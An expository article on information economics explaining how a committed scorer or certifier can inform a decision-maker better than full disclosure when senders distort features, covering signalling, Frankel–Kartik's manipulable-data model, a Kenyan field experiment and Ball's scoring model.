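# How a certifier or scorer that commits to its rule can tell a receiver more than full disclosure would

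## The three parties, and what it means for the receiver to learn more

In certification and scoring, a third party examines a person or firm and passes a summary to someone who has a decision to make. Credit scores, bond ratings, school grades and energy labels all work this way. The theory of these arrangements is part of information economics, the study of dealings between people who know different things. Much of that theory concerns how much the decision-maker learns from the summary, compared with seeing the underlying data or getting no information.

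A bank deciding on a loan wants to know how likely the applicant is to repay, but it cannot observe this. It sees only a credit score, which a scoring company has computed from the applicant's file. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) models cases like this one. Its leading example is the FICO score, which has about 90 per cent of the American market and uses factors such as the length of a consumer's credit history and the credit utilisation rate, the share of available credit in use.

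The borrower here is the *sender*, the party being assessed, who wants the bank to think well of it. The bank is the *receiver*, and the scoring company is the *intermediary*. The bank wants to predict creditworthiness, which is the *latent trait*, or quality. The entries in the file are *features*. A sender can often change a feature without becoming more creditworthy. For example, a consumer who spreads the same spending over several cards lowers the utilisation rate but not the chance of default. That change in the feature is *distortion*, and the value the feature would have had without it is the *intrinsic level*. *Distortion ability* is how easily a given sender can distort a feature, which only the sender knows.

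The *scoring rule* is the published map from features to score. (Statisticians also use the phrase for formulas that reward forecasters.) When the intermediary issues a pass, a grade or a label, the report is called a *certificate* and the intermediary a certifier. In models of certificates, the seller usually chooses whether to apply for one, whereas borrowers have credit files whether they want them or not.

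The last term, *commitment*, means that the intermediary announces its rule beforehand and keeps to it, even when it would benefit from breaking it. Most of the theory assumes this, though it is a strong assumption to make about a company that sells ratings. The receiver in Ball's model cannot commit, so it reads the score and then does whatever looks best.

### Measuring what the receiver knows

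Suppose the receiver's decision is a number y, its estimate of the trait θ, and that it loses (y − θ)², the square of its error. *Mean squared error* is the average of this loss over all the senders who might turn up. Let s be the report the receiver has seen, and write m for E[θ | s], the average trait among senders with that report. Then

E[(y − θ)² | s] = (y − m)² + 2(y − m) · E[m − θ | s] + E[(m − θ)² | s]

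= (y − m)² + Var(θ | s).

The middle term is zero because m is the average of θ given s. Only (y − m)² depends on the decision, and it is zero when y = m, so the best estimate is the conditional expectation. The remaining loss is the variance of the trait among senders who share a report. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) calls this loss the cost of uncertainty, which is the gap in payoff between someone who knows the truth and someone who has to guess.

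For example, a bank might face four equally common kinds of borrower, with quality 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without a report, it guesses 2.5 for everyone, and its mean squared error is 1.25. A certificate that separates the top two kinds from the bottom two leads the bank to guess 3.5 and 1.5, each off by 0.5, so the error drops to 0.25. A certificate that only identifies the 1s leaves the bank guessing 3 for everyone else, for an error of 0.5. The even split is better by this measure.

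Splitting the borrowers between 2 and 3 is not better for every bank than picking out the 1s. Suppose a bank earns 1 on a loan to anyone of quality 2 or above and loses 3 on a loan to a 1. If the certificate picks out the 1s, the bank lends to everybody else and makes 0.75 per applicant. If the certificate splits the borrowers between 2 and 3, a loan in the bottom half loses 1 on average, so the bank lends only to the top half and makes 0.5. The ranking by mean squared error also depends on the mix of borrowers. With 45 per cent 1s, 45 per cent 2s and 5 per cent each of 3s and 4s, picking out the 1s gives the lower error, about 0.21 compared with 0.25 for the split between 2 and 3.

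In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proposed a ranking that, as Frankel and Kamenica point out, does not depend on a particular prior or decision problem. It compares "experiments", meaning sources of reports whose odds depend on the trait. One experiment is a *garbling* of another if somebody could produce its reports by merging or scrambling the other's reports, without further information about the trait. The original is then more informative in the sense that every decision-maker who maximises expected utility prefers it to the garbling, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) state in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*.

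Blackwell's criterion leaves many pairs unranked, including the two certificates above, because neither is a garbling of the other. Mean squared error ranks every pair and agrees with Blackwell's criterion wherever that criterion applies. Elsewhere, its ranking is valid only for one kind of decision and one population. Most of the results on scoring use mean squared error, so "better informed" in those results means better informed for estimating the trait.

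### Why a summary should never win

An intermediary computes a score only from the features, so the score is a garbling of the features. A bank with the whole file could compute the score itself and ignore the rest. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) starts from the textbook position that information is always valuable to a rational decision-maker. How, then, could a score be more useful to the bank than the whole file?

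If the borrower's file stayed the same, a score computed from it couldn't tell the bank more than the file itself. But borrowers who know that banks will read their utilisation rate, and roughly how much weight it carries, manage the rate accordingly. Changing what the bank sees therefore changes what is in the file. The relevant comparison is between the bank's error when it reads the features and its error when it reads the score, with borrowers responding in each case to what the bank reads. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply to this comparison, because the score is a garbling of different data from the features the bank would see under full disclosure.

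Ball attributes the possible gain to the receiver's inability to commit. A bank might want to promise to give utilisation less weight, so that borrowers would put less effort into managing it. But if borrowers believed the promise, the utilisation rate would become a better guide to risk, and a bank that could see the rate would want to give it more weight after all. A bank that sees only the score cannot recover the utilisation rate from it, so it cannot make that adjustment.

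### Two markets with nothing for an intermediary to do

All this assumes that something goes wrong when the receiver deals with the sender directly, but in two classic results nothing does.

One is the unravelling argument, which Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, applied to markets where buyers cannot tell good from bad and so pay for the average. In Viscusi's phrase, the process "unravels from the top down". Suppose the four kinds of borrower are instead four kinds of seller, each able to prove its quality at no cost. If nobody proves anything, the price is 2.5. Sellers of quality 3 and 4 can get more by proving their quality. Once they do, the price of an unproven good falls to 1.5, so sellers of quality 2 gain by proving their quality too. That leaves only sellers of quality 1, so buyers infer that any seller who proves nothing is a 1.

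A seller can have reason to disclose its product's quality fully even without competitors. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a monopolist that deals with each customer only once. It sells boxes that hold anything from zero to 100 apples, and it may be vague but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, a buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller's best reply is to print the true number.

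*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that when a salesman holds data x about a product and may report as much of it as he likes, the buyer ends up purchasing exactly as if he had seen all the data. The salesman could always report x exactly, so for every x, whatever he does report must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as E[θ | x]. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so they have the same overall mean as E[θ | x]. Since the buyer's estimate is never below E[θ | x] and the two have the same mean, they are equal.

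The argument depends heavily on what the buyer can check. A buyer can verify a diamond's weight but not, Grossman notes, a promise that the product will "make the buyer happy". Milgrom concedes that verification takes "an extreme form" in the model, where the buyer can confirm even the statement that the salesman has reported everything he knows. In a variant where the buyer can take in only a few of the available facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most flattering ones.

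The other result needs no verification, only a signal that costs more for some people than for others. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973), workers have productivity 1 or 2, and y units of education cost a low-productivity worker y but a high-productivity worker only y/2. Education adds nothing to output. If employers believe that anyone with at least y* units has productivity 2 and anyone with less has productivity 1, they pay accordingly. Low-productivity workers then get no education if 1 > 2 − y*, and high-productivity workers get exactly y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* is between 1 and 2, and employers then correctly infer each worker's productivity from education.

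This follows from *single crossing*, which means that an extra unit of the signal costs better senders less, so some level of it is worth reaching only for good senders. With full separation the receiver's mean squared error is zero, and no score could lower it. The workers may still prefer that the signal did not exist. If half of them are low types, an employer who could not tell them apart would pay everyone 1.5, which is more than even the high types net under separation. Mean squared error does not include the cost of signaling.

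Full separation is also a weaker benchmark because it is not the only equilibrium. Spence shows that everyone may instead choose zero education and earn the average wage. Theorists usually rule out that outcome with a *refinement*, a restriction on what a receiver may believe after an unexpected signal. *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* (Cho and Sobel, 1990) shows that, in games where better types find it easier to send high signals, a standard refinement leaves a single outcome, in which all types separate except possibly some at the top.

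Joseph Stiglitz objected to this style of reasoning early on, and Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, applies the objection to Spence's example. The best-known refinement selects separation no matter how rare the low types are. If they make up 2 per cent of workers, pooling gives everybody 1.98, while separation at the lowest workable level of education gives low types 1 and high types 1.5, so it is hard to see why anyone would go to college. Zeng's criterion favours the outcome that is best for the highest type, which here is pooling whenever low types are fewer than half. At 2 per cent, the receiver has little to gain from telling workers apart, because the variance of productivity is only about 0.02. At 40 per cent the variance is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25, and an intermediary that could sort the workers would be much more useful. Single crossing therefore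 makes full separation possible, but showing that it will happen takes a further argument.

### What has to fail, and the two benchmarks

Each of the later models drops an assumption that one of these results needs.

In Spence's market, the cost of the signal depends only on quality, whereas Ball lets senders differ in distortion ability for reasons unrelated to quality. If all senders had the same distortion ability, they would inflate a feature by the same amount and the receiver could subtract it. When distortion ability varies, a strong credit file may belong to a reliable borrower or to one who is good at making the file look better.

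Unravelling requires that participation be free and that sellers know their quality and can prove it. If proof carries a fee, sellers near the bottom stay silent because the gain would not cover it, and the design of the certificate starts to affect which sellers seek one. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, credit the economist Ronald Dye with observing that if some sellers have no evidence to show, silence is no longer a clear sign of low quality, and sellers with bad results can hide among the uninformed. Real markets do stop short of full disclosure. Asseyer and Weksler cite US municipal bonds, where about half of issues have no credit rating.

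Two extremes serve as benchmarks for any rule. Under *no disclosure*, the receiver knows only how the trait is distributed in the population, and its mean squared error is the variance of the trait, which is 1.25 in the example with four kinds of borrower. As long as the trait does not change, no rule can leave a receiver who understands the rule worse informed than this, because the average variance within groups never exceeds the variance of the whole population.

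Under *full disclosure*, the receiver sees every feature, or the exact test result, and senders know that it will. The receiver's error may still be above zero, because the features may measure the trait badly, senders may have distorted them, or some sellers may never have taken the test. An intermediary can choose full disclosure as its rule, so, as Ball notes, the most accurate rule available to it is at least as accurate as full disclosure. An intermediary that wants to earn a fee has no particular reason to choose the most accurate rule.

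## How hidden differences in the ability to distort destroy information

Employers in Spence's model can infer every worker's productivity only because nothing else about a worker affects the cost of education. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) analyze what the receiver loses when senders also differ in their ability to distort. Their model has one feature and no intermediary.

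The framework goes back to Prendergast and Topel (1996), who studied firms that learn about their workers through supervisors with favourites. Stronger incentives for effort left such a firm knowing less about how well a worker suited the job. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) used similar equations to study managers who bias their earnings reports, as did Bénabou and Tirole (2006) for people who do good partly for show. Frankel and Kartik's earlier paper, *Muddled Information* (2019), represented the observer only by a belief that the sender cares about. Their later model gives the observer a decision to make and a loss from getting it wrong, so one can ask what the observer would gain by committing to a rule.

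### How much a sender distorts

The receiver publishes a linear rule, y = a + bx, where x is the feature and y is the decision. The *weight* b is how far the decision moves when the feature rises by one unit. The trait the receiver wants to predict is the intrinsic level η, so an undistorted feature would reveal it exactly.

A sender who adds distortion d shows the feature x = η + d and pays d²/(2mδ) for it. Here δ is the sender's distortion ability, and m measures how easily senders in general can distort this feature. The sender's payoff is the decision minus the cost:

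a + b(η + d) − d²/(2mδ).

One more unit of distortion raises the decision by b and the cost by d/(mδ). The sender stops where the two are equal, which is at d = mbδ, and so

x = η + mbδ.

For example, with m = 1 and a weight of 0.5, a sender of ability 2 raises the feature by 1, which raises the decision by 0.5 and costs the sender 0.25. This choice doesn't depend on the intrinsic level, so strong and weak borrowers with the same ability to distort add the same amount.

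If all senders have the same ability, the receiver loses nothing, because it can subtract the common amount mbδ. Distortion still lowers each sender's payoff by mb²δ/2 even though it misleads nobody, and a sender who stopped would do worse because the receiver would still subtract mbδ. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a related setting in which the statistician knows how much distortion will reduce future senders' payoffs, and it gives a procedure for making predictions manipulation-proof. The law in the title, named after the second author, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control.

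Differences in the ability to distort are harder to deal with. Suppose one borrower has intrinsic level 3 and ability 1, while another has intrinsic level 2.5 and ability 2. At a weight of 0.5, both show a feature of 3.5, so the data can't distinguish them. At a weight of 1, they show 4 and 4.5, so the borrower with the lower intrinsic level looks better.

The receiver can still subtract the average distortion, which leaves η + mb(δ − δ̄), where δ̄ is the average ability. The second term is noise to anyone estimating η. If ability is uncorrelated with the trait, this noise has variance m²b²Var(δ), which grows with the square of the weight, so the feature becomes less informative about the trait as the receiver relies on it more. With m and both variances equal to 1, differences in the trait account for 80 per cent of the feature's variance at a weight of 0.5, but only half at a weight of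 1.

### The fixed point

Suppose the receiver first collects data while nothing depends on the feature, so nobody distorts it. A regression of the trait on the feature then gives a coefficient of 1, and the receiver uses that as its weight. Frankel and Kartik call this the naive policy. In the example with all variances 1, the receiver's mean squared error under this policy is 1, the same as if it had ignored the feature, even if it corrects for the average distortion.

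A receiver that notices the trouble can run the regression again on the new data. When senders are responding to a weight b, the coefficient is the covariance of the feature and the trait divided by the variance of the feature:

Cov(x, η)/Var(x) = 1/(1 + b²).

At b = 1 the regression coefficient is 0.5. If the receiver adopts 0.5 as its weight, senders distort less and the next regression gives 0.8. The following values are 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the sequence converges to about 0.68. This is the *fixed point*, the weight that equals the regression coefficient it induces, and it solves b(1 + b²) = 1. At the fixed point, neither the receiver nor the senders have a reason to change what they do, given what the other side is doing, so it is an equilibrium of the signalling game, in which the receiver does not commit to a rule.

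Re-estimation does not always reach the fixed point. If m is 3 instead of 1, the fixed point is about 0.40, but repeated regressions end up alternating between weights of about 0.87 and 0.13. A high weight makes the data much less informative, so the next regression gives a low weight. The data then become more informative, and the following regression gives a high weight again.

Frankel and Kartik also interpret the fixed point as the outcome of a competitive market. One bank among many has little influence on how borrowers manage their files. If it gave the file less weight than the data warranted, it would make worse loans than its rivals without much reducing distortion, because borrowers would still distort their files to impress the other banks. Each bank therefore uses the file as well as it can, and the banks' combined reliance on the file keeps it noisy. Frankel and Kartik suggest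 that, for the same reason, admissions become less accurate as competition between colleges increases.

### Why higher stakes make the feature less informative

A higher m can also mean that every sender has more at stake. Suppose that distortion costs all senders the same, but they differ in how much they want a high decision, and a sender values a one-unit increase in the decision at mδ. The response is again x = η + mbδ.

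Tripling the stakes triples every sender's distortion at a given weight. The gaps between good and bad distorters triple too, while the spread of the trait stays the same. The receiver responds by lowering the weight, but not enough to restore the lost information. If it cut the weight to a third, distortion would fall to its old level and the feature would be as informative as before, so the receiver would want to go back to the old weight. The new fixed point lies between a third of the old weight and the old weight.

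The figures below keep both variances at 1 and the correlation at zero. An error of 1 means that the receiver learns nothing.

| Stakes, m | Fixed-point weight | Error at fixed point | Best committed weight | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.152 | 0.77 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.596 | 0.33 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.16 | 0.771 |

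More variation in ability has the same effect as higher stakes. The error relative to the variance of the trait depends only on the correlation and on the ratio of m times the standard deviation of ability to the standard deviation of the trait. An exam is a worse guide to what students know when it decides more of their future or when only some of them can afford coaching.

### Why the receiver should use less than the data warrant

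The last two columns of the table describe a receiver that chooses its weight in advance and keeps to it. It does better than the fixed point at every level of stakes, always with a lower weight. To explain this, Frankel and Kartik split the receiver's error into two parts. Let η̂ be the best linear estimate of the trait from the feature, given how senders are behaving. Then

E[(y − η)²] = E[(η̂ − η)²] + E[(y − η̂)²].

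The first term is *information loss*, the error that would remain if the receiver made the best linear use of its data. The second is *misallocation loss*, the extra error from using the data any other way. With all variances 1 and no correlation, the two terms are as follows.

| Weight | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.416 | 0.498 |
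| 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |

When the receiver puts zero weight on the feature, the feature is perfectly informative but unused. At the fixed point, the receiver makes the best use of the information that remains after its own weighting has made the feature less informative.

Misallocation loss is at its minimum at the fixed point, so a small move away from there hardly raises it, while information loss falls steadily as the weight comes down. If the receiver lowers its weight by 0.01 from the fixed point, information loss falls by about 0.0064 and misallocation loss rises by about 0.0004. If it lowers the weight by 0.1, information loss falls by 0.064 and misallocation loss rises by 0.036. The gain is roughly proportional to the size of the reduction, while the added misallocation loss grows with its square. Some reduction therefore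 makes the receiver better off, and the best weight is the one at which a further small reduction would add as much misallocation loss as it removed in information loss.

In this example the total error at weight b is (1 − b)² + b⁴. It is smallest when 2b³ + b = 1, which gives a weight of about 0.59.

That argument shows only that a slightly lower weight gives less error than the fixed point. Frankel and Kartik also prove that the best linear rule is unique and that its weight is positive and lower than that of every positive fixed point, whatever the correlation between ability and the trait. This proof is harder because the total error need not be a bowl-shaped function of the weight and there can be several fixed points.

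The improvement from 0.318 to 0.289 is only about 9 per cent. Commitment can help far more when worse senders are better at distorting, as may happen on a sales platform where the sellers who buy fake reviews also cut corners on the product. Consider the extreme case where the ability to distort falls in a straight line as quality rises, and let the ratio of spreads defined above be just over a quarter. If the receiver commits to a weight of 2, each extra unit of quality comes with about half a unit less distortion, so the feature rises by about half a unit. A weight of 2 turns that back into almost the right decision, and the receiver learns almost everything about quality. Without commitment, the only fixed point is a weight near 4, where distortion cancels the differences in quality, so all sellers look nearly alike and the receiver learns almost nothing.

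Positive correlation between quality and the ability to distort has milder effects. Distortion is then partly a sign of quality, much as education is in Spence's model, and the error under the best rule falls as the correlation rises.

### The promise the receiver wants to break

The receiver has a reason to abandon the weight of 0.59 once senders have responded to it. The data are then less distorted than at the fixed point, and a regression on them gives a coefficient of 0.74. If the receiver switched to 0.74 after seeing the features, it would cut its error from 0.289 to 0.258. But senders who expected the switch would have distorted more. If they know that the receiver will always make the best use of whatever it sees, the outcome is the fixed point, with an error of 0.318.

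This is the commitment problem the bank faced when it wanted to promise to give utilisation less weight. Economists say that a receiver *screens* senders if it can commit to its decisions in advance, which it can't do in a signalling game. A search engine with a published policy and a reputation to protect might be able to commit, but a loan officer with the applicant's file open probably could not. Ball considers a substitute for commitment, an intermediary that combines several features into one score, but this doesn't help in the present model because it has only one feature.

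The case for a lower weight depends on what the receiver wants to know. Colleges may value the skill of preparing for a test as well as the knowledge behind it, in which case the ability to distort is part of what they want to measure. Frankel and Kartik consider a receiver whose target puts a share κ on this ability and the rest on the intrinsic level, with the two uncorrelated. At m = 1, if κ exceeds about 0.38, the receiver should instead commit to a higher weight than the fixed point, because strong incentives bring out differences in ability. A higher weight can also be better when the receiver benefits directly from high features, as a firm does if the feature is a worker's output. A government that cares about the effort its citizens waste on gaming an eligibility rule should lower the weight further.

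If the trait and ability follow a joint normal distribution, or one of a wider family with similar symmetry, the linear fixed point remains an equilibrium even when both sides may use any strategy. No such result covers the committed rule, so 0.59 is the best weight among linear rules, but some curved rule might do better. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple variant that a flatter rule also helps when all senders have equal ability but the feature has a ceiling, so that many of them bunch at the top. In all these cases, distortion is a matter of degree, unlike in models where a sender can falsify a test result outright.

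### A field experiment in Kenya

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name *strategic classification*. Hardt and colleagues (2016) found that designing a near-optimal rule is computationally intractable in general. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* proves that for any non-linear rule, some linear rule guarantees the decision-maker at least as much. Almost all of this work is theoretical. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested such a rule on people who had money to gain by distorting, and know of no earlier attempt.

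They chose Kenya because lenders there decide on small loans by looking at how applicants use their phones. In one survey from the time, 27 per cent of adults had such a loan outstanding. Applicants try to game these systems. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, then taken $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to its predictions about them. With the Busara Center in Nairobi, they installed it on the phones of 1,557 adults. It recorded more than 1,000 features, such as how many texts a person sent and when, and it set a new challenge every week. In control weeks the payment did not depend on how people used their phones, so the researchers used those weeks to estimate intrinsic levels. In other weeks the app offered a randomly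 chosen payment for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to distort.

Texting was the easiest behaviour to change. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. People also differed in their ability to distort, as the theory requires. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change a behaviour as someone at the 10th. The behaviours that were easiest to change on average were also the ones on which people differed most, so an easily distorted feature is noisy as well as inflated. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the size of the payment, as a quadratic cost implies, though people reacted less to penalties than to rewards.

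In the last phase, the app offered users up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they were, say, high earners. The researchers randomised the prediction rule and how much of it users saw. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard regression method that drops weak features and shrinks the weights on the rest, and did not account for distortion. The "strategy-robust" rule used the estimated costs to choose the weights that would predict best after people had responded to them. Users saw either the formula, with a calculator for working out their earnings, or only the target.

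The LASSO rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call. The robust rule cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, added a deduction of 0.121 cents for evening texts, which are harder to manipulate, and lowered the amount added for calls only slightly, to 0.542 cents.

Björkegren and colleagues measured a rule's error as the square root of the mean squared gap between what it paid and what it would have paid based on the truth. On data from the control weeks, LASSO had a slightly lower error than the robust rule, $3.66 against $3.74. When users could see the formula, the robust rule had the lower error, $4.13 against $4.64 averaged over all the targets (p = 0.021), and its mean squared error was about a fifth lower. Compared with keeping the formula secret, revealing it raised the error by 23 per cent for LASSO and 9.3 per cent for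 the robust rule. For income alone, the errors of the two revealed rules differed by $0.19, which chance could easily have produced (p = 0.495).

This is good evidence that a rule designed to account for distortion predicts better than one designed without it, at least for these targets. The choice of targets probably makes the advantage look larger. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured targets for which the two rules differed enough, and that this tends to select cases more sensitive to manipulation. This criterion was not in their registered plan. Some participants also took part in both the training and testing phases. Excluding those who had earlier been paid for a behaviour in the rule they later faced makes little difference, with errors of $4.11 and $4.68.

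The experiment's evidence on the mechanism is more mixed. Björkegren and colleagues checked how well different versions of their model ranked the revealed rules by accuracy. A version without unpredictable differences in people's ability to distort did no better than assuming that nobody distorts. Adding those differences improved the ranking, as one would expect if unequal ability destroys information. But distortion did less harm than the model predicted. The revealed LASSO rules had an error of $4.64, far below the predicted $7.78. The robust rule seems to have worked by avoiding the most vulnerable features, even though the model got the amount of distortion wrong.

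The experiment barely tests the step from 0.68 to 0.59. The researchers fitted its ordinary rule to undistorted data and never updated it, so it corresponds to the naive weight of 1. A real lender would re-estimate its rule as borrowers adapted, but the researchers did this only in simulations based on their estimated costs. After about four rounds, the ordinary rule came close to the robust one, then got worse again. The deterioration was small for income, but for a measure of intelligence the rule ended up less accurate than before any updating.

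## How a committed score beats full disclosure

When there is only one feature, a linear score cannot help the receiver, because anyone who knows the rule can work back from the score to the feature. With two or more features, many different files produce the same score, so the receiver cannot tell which one it is dealing with. Ball (2025, *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*) shows how an intermediary can use this uncertainty to improve the receiver's decisions.

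### The model

The intermediary first announces its scoring rule. The sender knows the rule, its own intrinsic levels η₁, …, ηₖ on k features, and its distortion abilities δ₁, …, δₖ. It does not know its own quality θ. It chooses a distortion dⱼ for each feature j, which then takes the value xⱼ = ηⱼ + dⱼ. The intermediary observes the features and issues the score. The receiver sees the score but not the features, and makes a decision y.

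The receiver loses (y − θ)², and the sender's payoff is

y − ½(d₁²/δ₁ + … + dₖ²/δₖ).

The intermediary has the same payoff as the receiver, so it wants the decision to be accurate. Ball suggests picturing it as a monopolist that sells its scores to the receiver and keeps a fixed share of their value. FICO is reasonably close to this, because lenders need its score for mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

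The trait, the intrinsic levels and the abilities have a joint *elliptical* distribution. The best-known example is the normal distribution, in which points of equal density form ellipses around the mean. Other elliptical distributions have the same ellipses, but their density falls off at a different rate or stops at a boundary. The model needs a boundary because a normal distribution would give some senders a negative distortion ability, and those senders would profit from distortion itself. A uniform distribution inside a suitable ellipsoid avoids this.

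The elliptical shape also makes the conditional expectation of the trait linear, so a linear regression recovers it exactly. For other distributions, the conditional expectation may be a curve, and the regression gives only the best straight-line approximation. The regression remains exact after senders respond to a linear rule, because they add a fixed multiple of their ability to each intrinsic level, and linear combinations of elliptical variables are elliptical.

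Ball also makes four assumptions about covariances. At least one intrinsic level is correlated with the trait. No combination of the intrinsic levels is redundant, even for someone who knows the abilities. Ability on one feature is never negatively correlated with ability on another. Ability is uncorrelated with the intrinsic levels and with the trait.

### What happens when the receiver sees everything

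Under full disclosure, the receiver and the sender play a signalling game. Suppose the receiver uses the rule y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ. The sender then distorts feature j by bⱼδⱼ, for the same reason as in the one-feature model. The receiver's best estimate is the regression of the trait on the distorted features, so in equilibrium

b = reg(θ | η + b∘δ).

The right-hand side is the list of regression coefficients, and b∘δ means the list b₁δ₁, …, bₖδₖ. This is the earlier fixed point with k equations instead of one.

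The equations are simplest in a special case that Ball calls uncorrelated errors. The trait has variance 1, and each intrinsic level is the trait plus some noise. The noise terms and the abilities are all uncorrelated with one another. For a given feature, let σε be the standard deviation of the noise and σδ the standard deviation of distortion ability. A feature with weight b then has total noise variance σε² + b²σδ². Let B be the sum of the weights on all the features. A regression leaves an error that is uncorrelated with every feature it uses, so for each feature

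1 − B = σε²b + σδ²b³,

with that feature's own b, σε and σδ. The receiver's mean squared error is 1 − B.

Ball proves that the signalling game has exactly one linear equilibrium. With a single feature and a positive weight, the equilibrium is unique because a higher weight makes the feature less informative. In equilibrium, the weight must equal the regression coefficient. Any higher weight would push the coefficient below the equilibrium weight, so the two could not be equal. A lower positive weight fails for the same reason, since the coefficient would then be above the equilibrium weight.

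This argument fails when features are correlated, because the coefficient on one feature then depends on the distortion of all the others. Ball instead splits the error of a linear rule into two parts. Let V be the error the rule would make on undistorted features, and let D be the variance that distortion adds to the decision, Var(b₁²δ₁ + … + bₖ²δₖ). The total error is V + D. A set of weights is an equilibrium exactly when it minimises

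V + ½D.

This function is strictly convex, so only one set of weights minimises it.

Full disclosure goes wrong because the receiver counts only half of the increase in D that comes from raising a feature's weight. With uncorrelated errors, a feature with weight b contributes σδ²b⁴ to D, which rises at the rate 4σδ²b³ as the weight goes up. A receiver who already has the features treats the distortion noise in each one as fixed at σδ²b², and so counts the variance as rising at the rate 2σδ²b³. The other half of the increase comes from senders, who distort more when the weight is higher, and the receiver has no reason to count it after the features have been disclosed.

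The game also has non-linear equilibria. Ball proves in an online appendix that none of them lets the receiver recover everything it would learn from the intrinsic levels, if no weighted combination of the abilities is the same for all senders.

### Obedience

Now suppose that the receiver sees only a score. The intermediary could report letters, colours or numbers on any scale, but a report affects the outcome only through the decision it leads to. The score might as well be a recommended decision,

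s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ,

provided that the receiver is willing to follow it. Economists call this argument the revelation principle, and the proviso is *obedience*.

The receiver's best estimate of the trait given s is a straight line in s. The receiver follows the recommendation if that line is y = s, so a regression of the trait on the score must have a slope of 1:

Cov(s, θ)/Var(s) = 1.

The intercept b₀ then makes the recommendation right on average. Obedience imposes only one condition of this kind, whereas full disclosure imposes k, because a receiver that sees every feature can check whether each one has the right weight. With two features, the receiver of a score knows that the file lies on the line b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ = s − b₀, but not where on the line.

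Under obedience, the intermediary can choose the proportions of the weights but not their overall size. If it issues a score whose slope is 1.1, the receiver moves its decision 10 per cent further from the average than the recommended decision. Senders who expect this distort more, which makes the score noisier, and the process settles at weights for which the slope is 1. With a single feature, there are no proportions to choose, so linear scoring and full disclosure give the same result. The intermediary could bring the slope down to 1 by adding random noise to the score, but Ball shows that it does better by enlarging the weights.

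The intermediary's problem is therefore to choose weights that

minimise Var(s − θ) subject to Var(s) = Cov(s, θ),

where senders distort the features in response to those weights. Full-disclosure weights satisfy the constraint. For any obedient score the error simplifies to Var(θ) − Cov(s, θ), which with uncorrelated errors is again 1 − B. The best score is then the obedient one with the largest sum of weights.

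### A worked example

Suppose a lender's file on each borrower has two features. Borrowers cannot distort feature 1, perhaps the length of their credit history, but it measures creditworthiness with a noise variance of 1. Feature 2, perhaps the share of available credit left unused, would measure creditworthiness perfectly if nobody distorted it, but borrowers' ability to distort it has variance 9. This is a limiting case of Ball's uncorrelated errors, where every feature has some noise and some variation in ability. Creditworthiness has variance 1, so with no disclosure the lender's error is 1.

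Under full disclosure, the two equilibrium conditions are

1 − B = b₁ and 1 − B = 9b₂³.

Both hold when each weight is 1/3. At that weight, distortion gives feature 2 a noise variance of 9 × (1/3)² = 1, the same as feature 1, so the lender has good reason to weight the two features equally. The lender's error is 0.333.

The intermediary can improve on this because it takes the senders' response into account. The noise variance in the score is b₁² + 9b₂⁴. At the full-disclosure weights, a small increase in b₁ raises this variance at the rate 2b₁ = 0.67, compared with 36b₂³ = 1.33 for b₂. Moving 0.01 of weight from feature 2 to feature 1 therefore lowers the variance from 0.222 to 0.216 without changing the sum of the weights. The slope of the trait on the score rises to about 1.009, so the intermediary can also raise both weights a little.

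The intermediary gains from further shifts until both features add noise at the same rate, which happens when b₁ = 18b₂³. Obedience requires

B = B² + b₁² + 9b₂⁴.

Together these equations give weights of 0.401 and 0.281. They add up to 0.682, so the error is 0.318. The next table gives the results for other proportions, after the receiver's reaction has determined the size of the weights.

| Ratio of b₁ to b₂ | b₁ | b₂ | Error |
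|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.194 | 0.389 | 0.417 |
| 1 (full disclosure) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1.42 (best score) | 0.401 | 0.281 | 0.318 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.223 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 0.476 | 0.159 | 0.366 |

The score beats full disclosure only when the ratio is between 1 and about 2.07. A score that puts too much weight on credit history loses more information about utilisation than it gains by reducing distortion.

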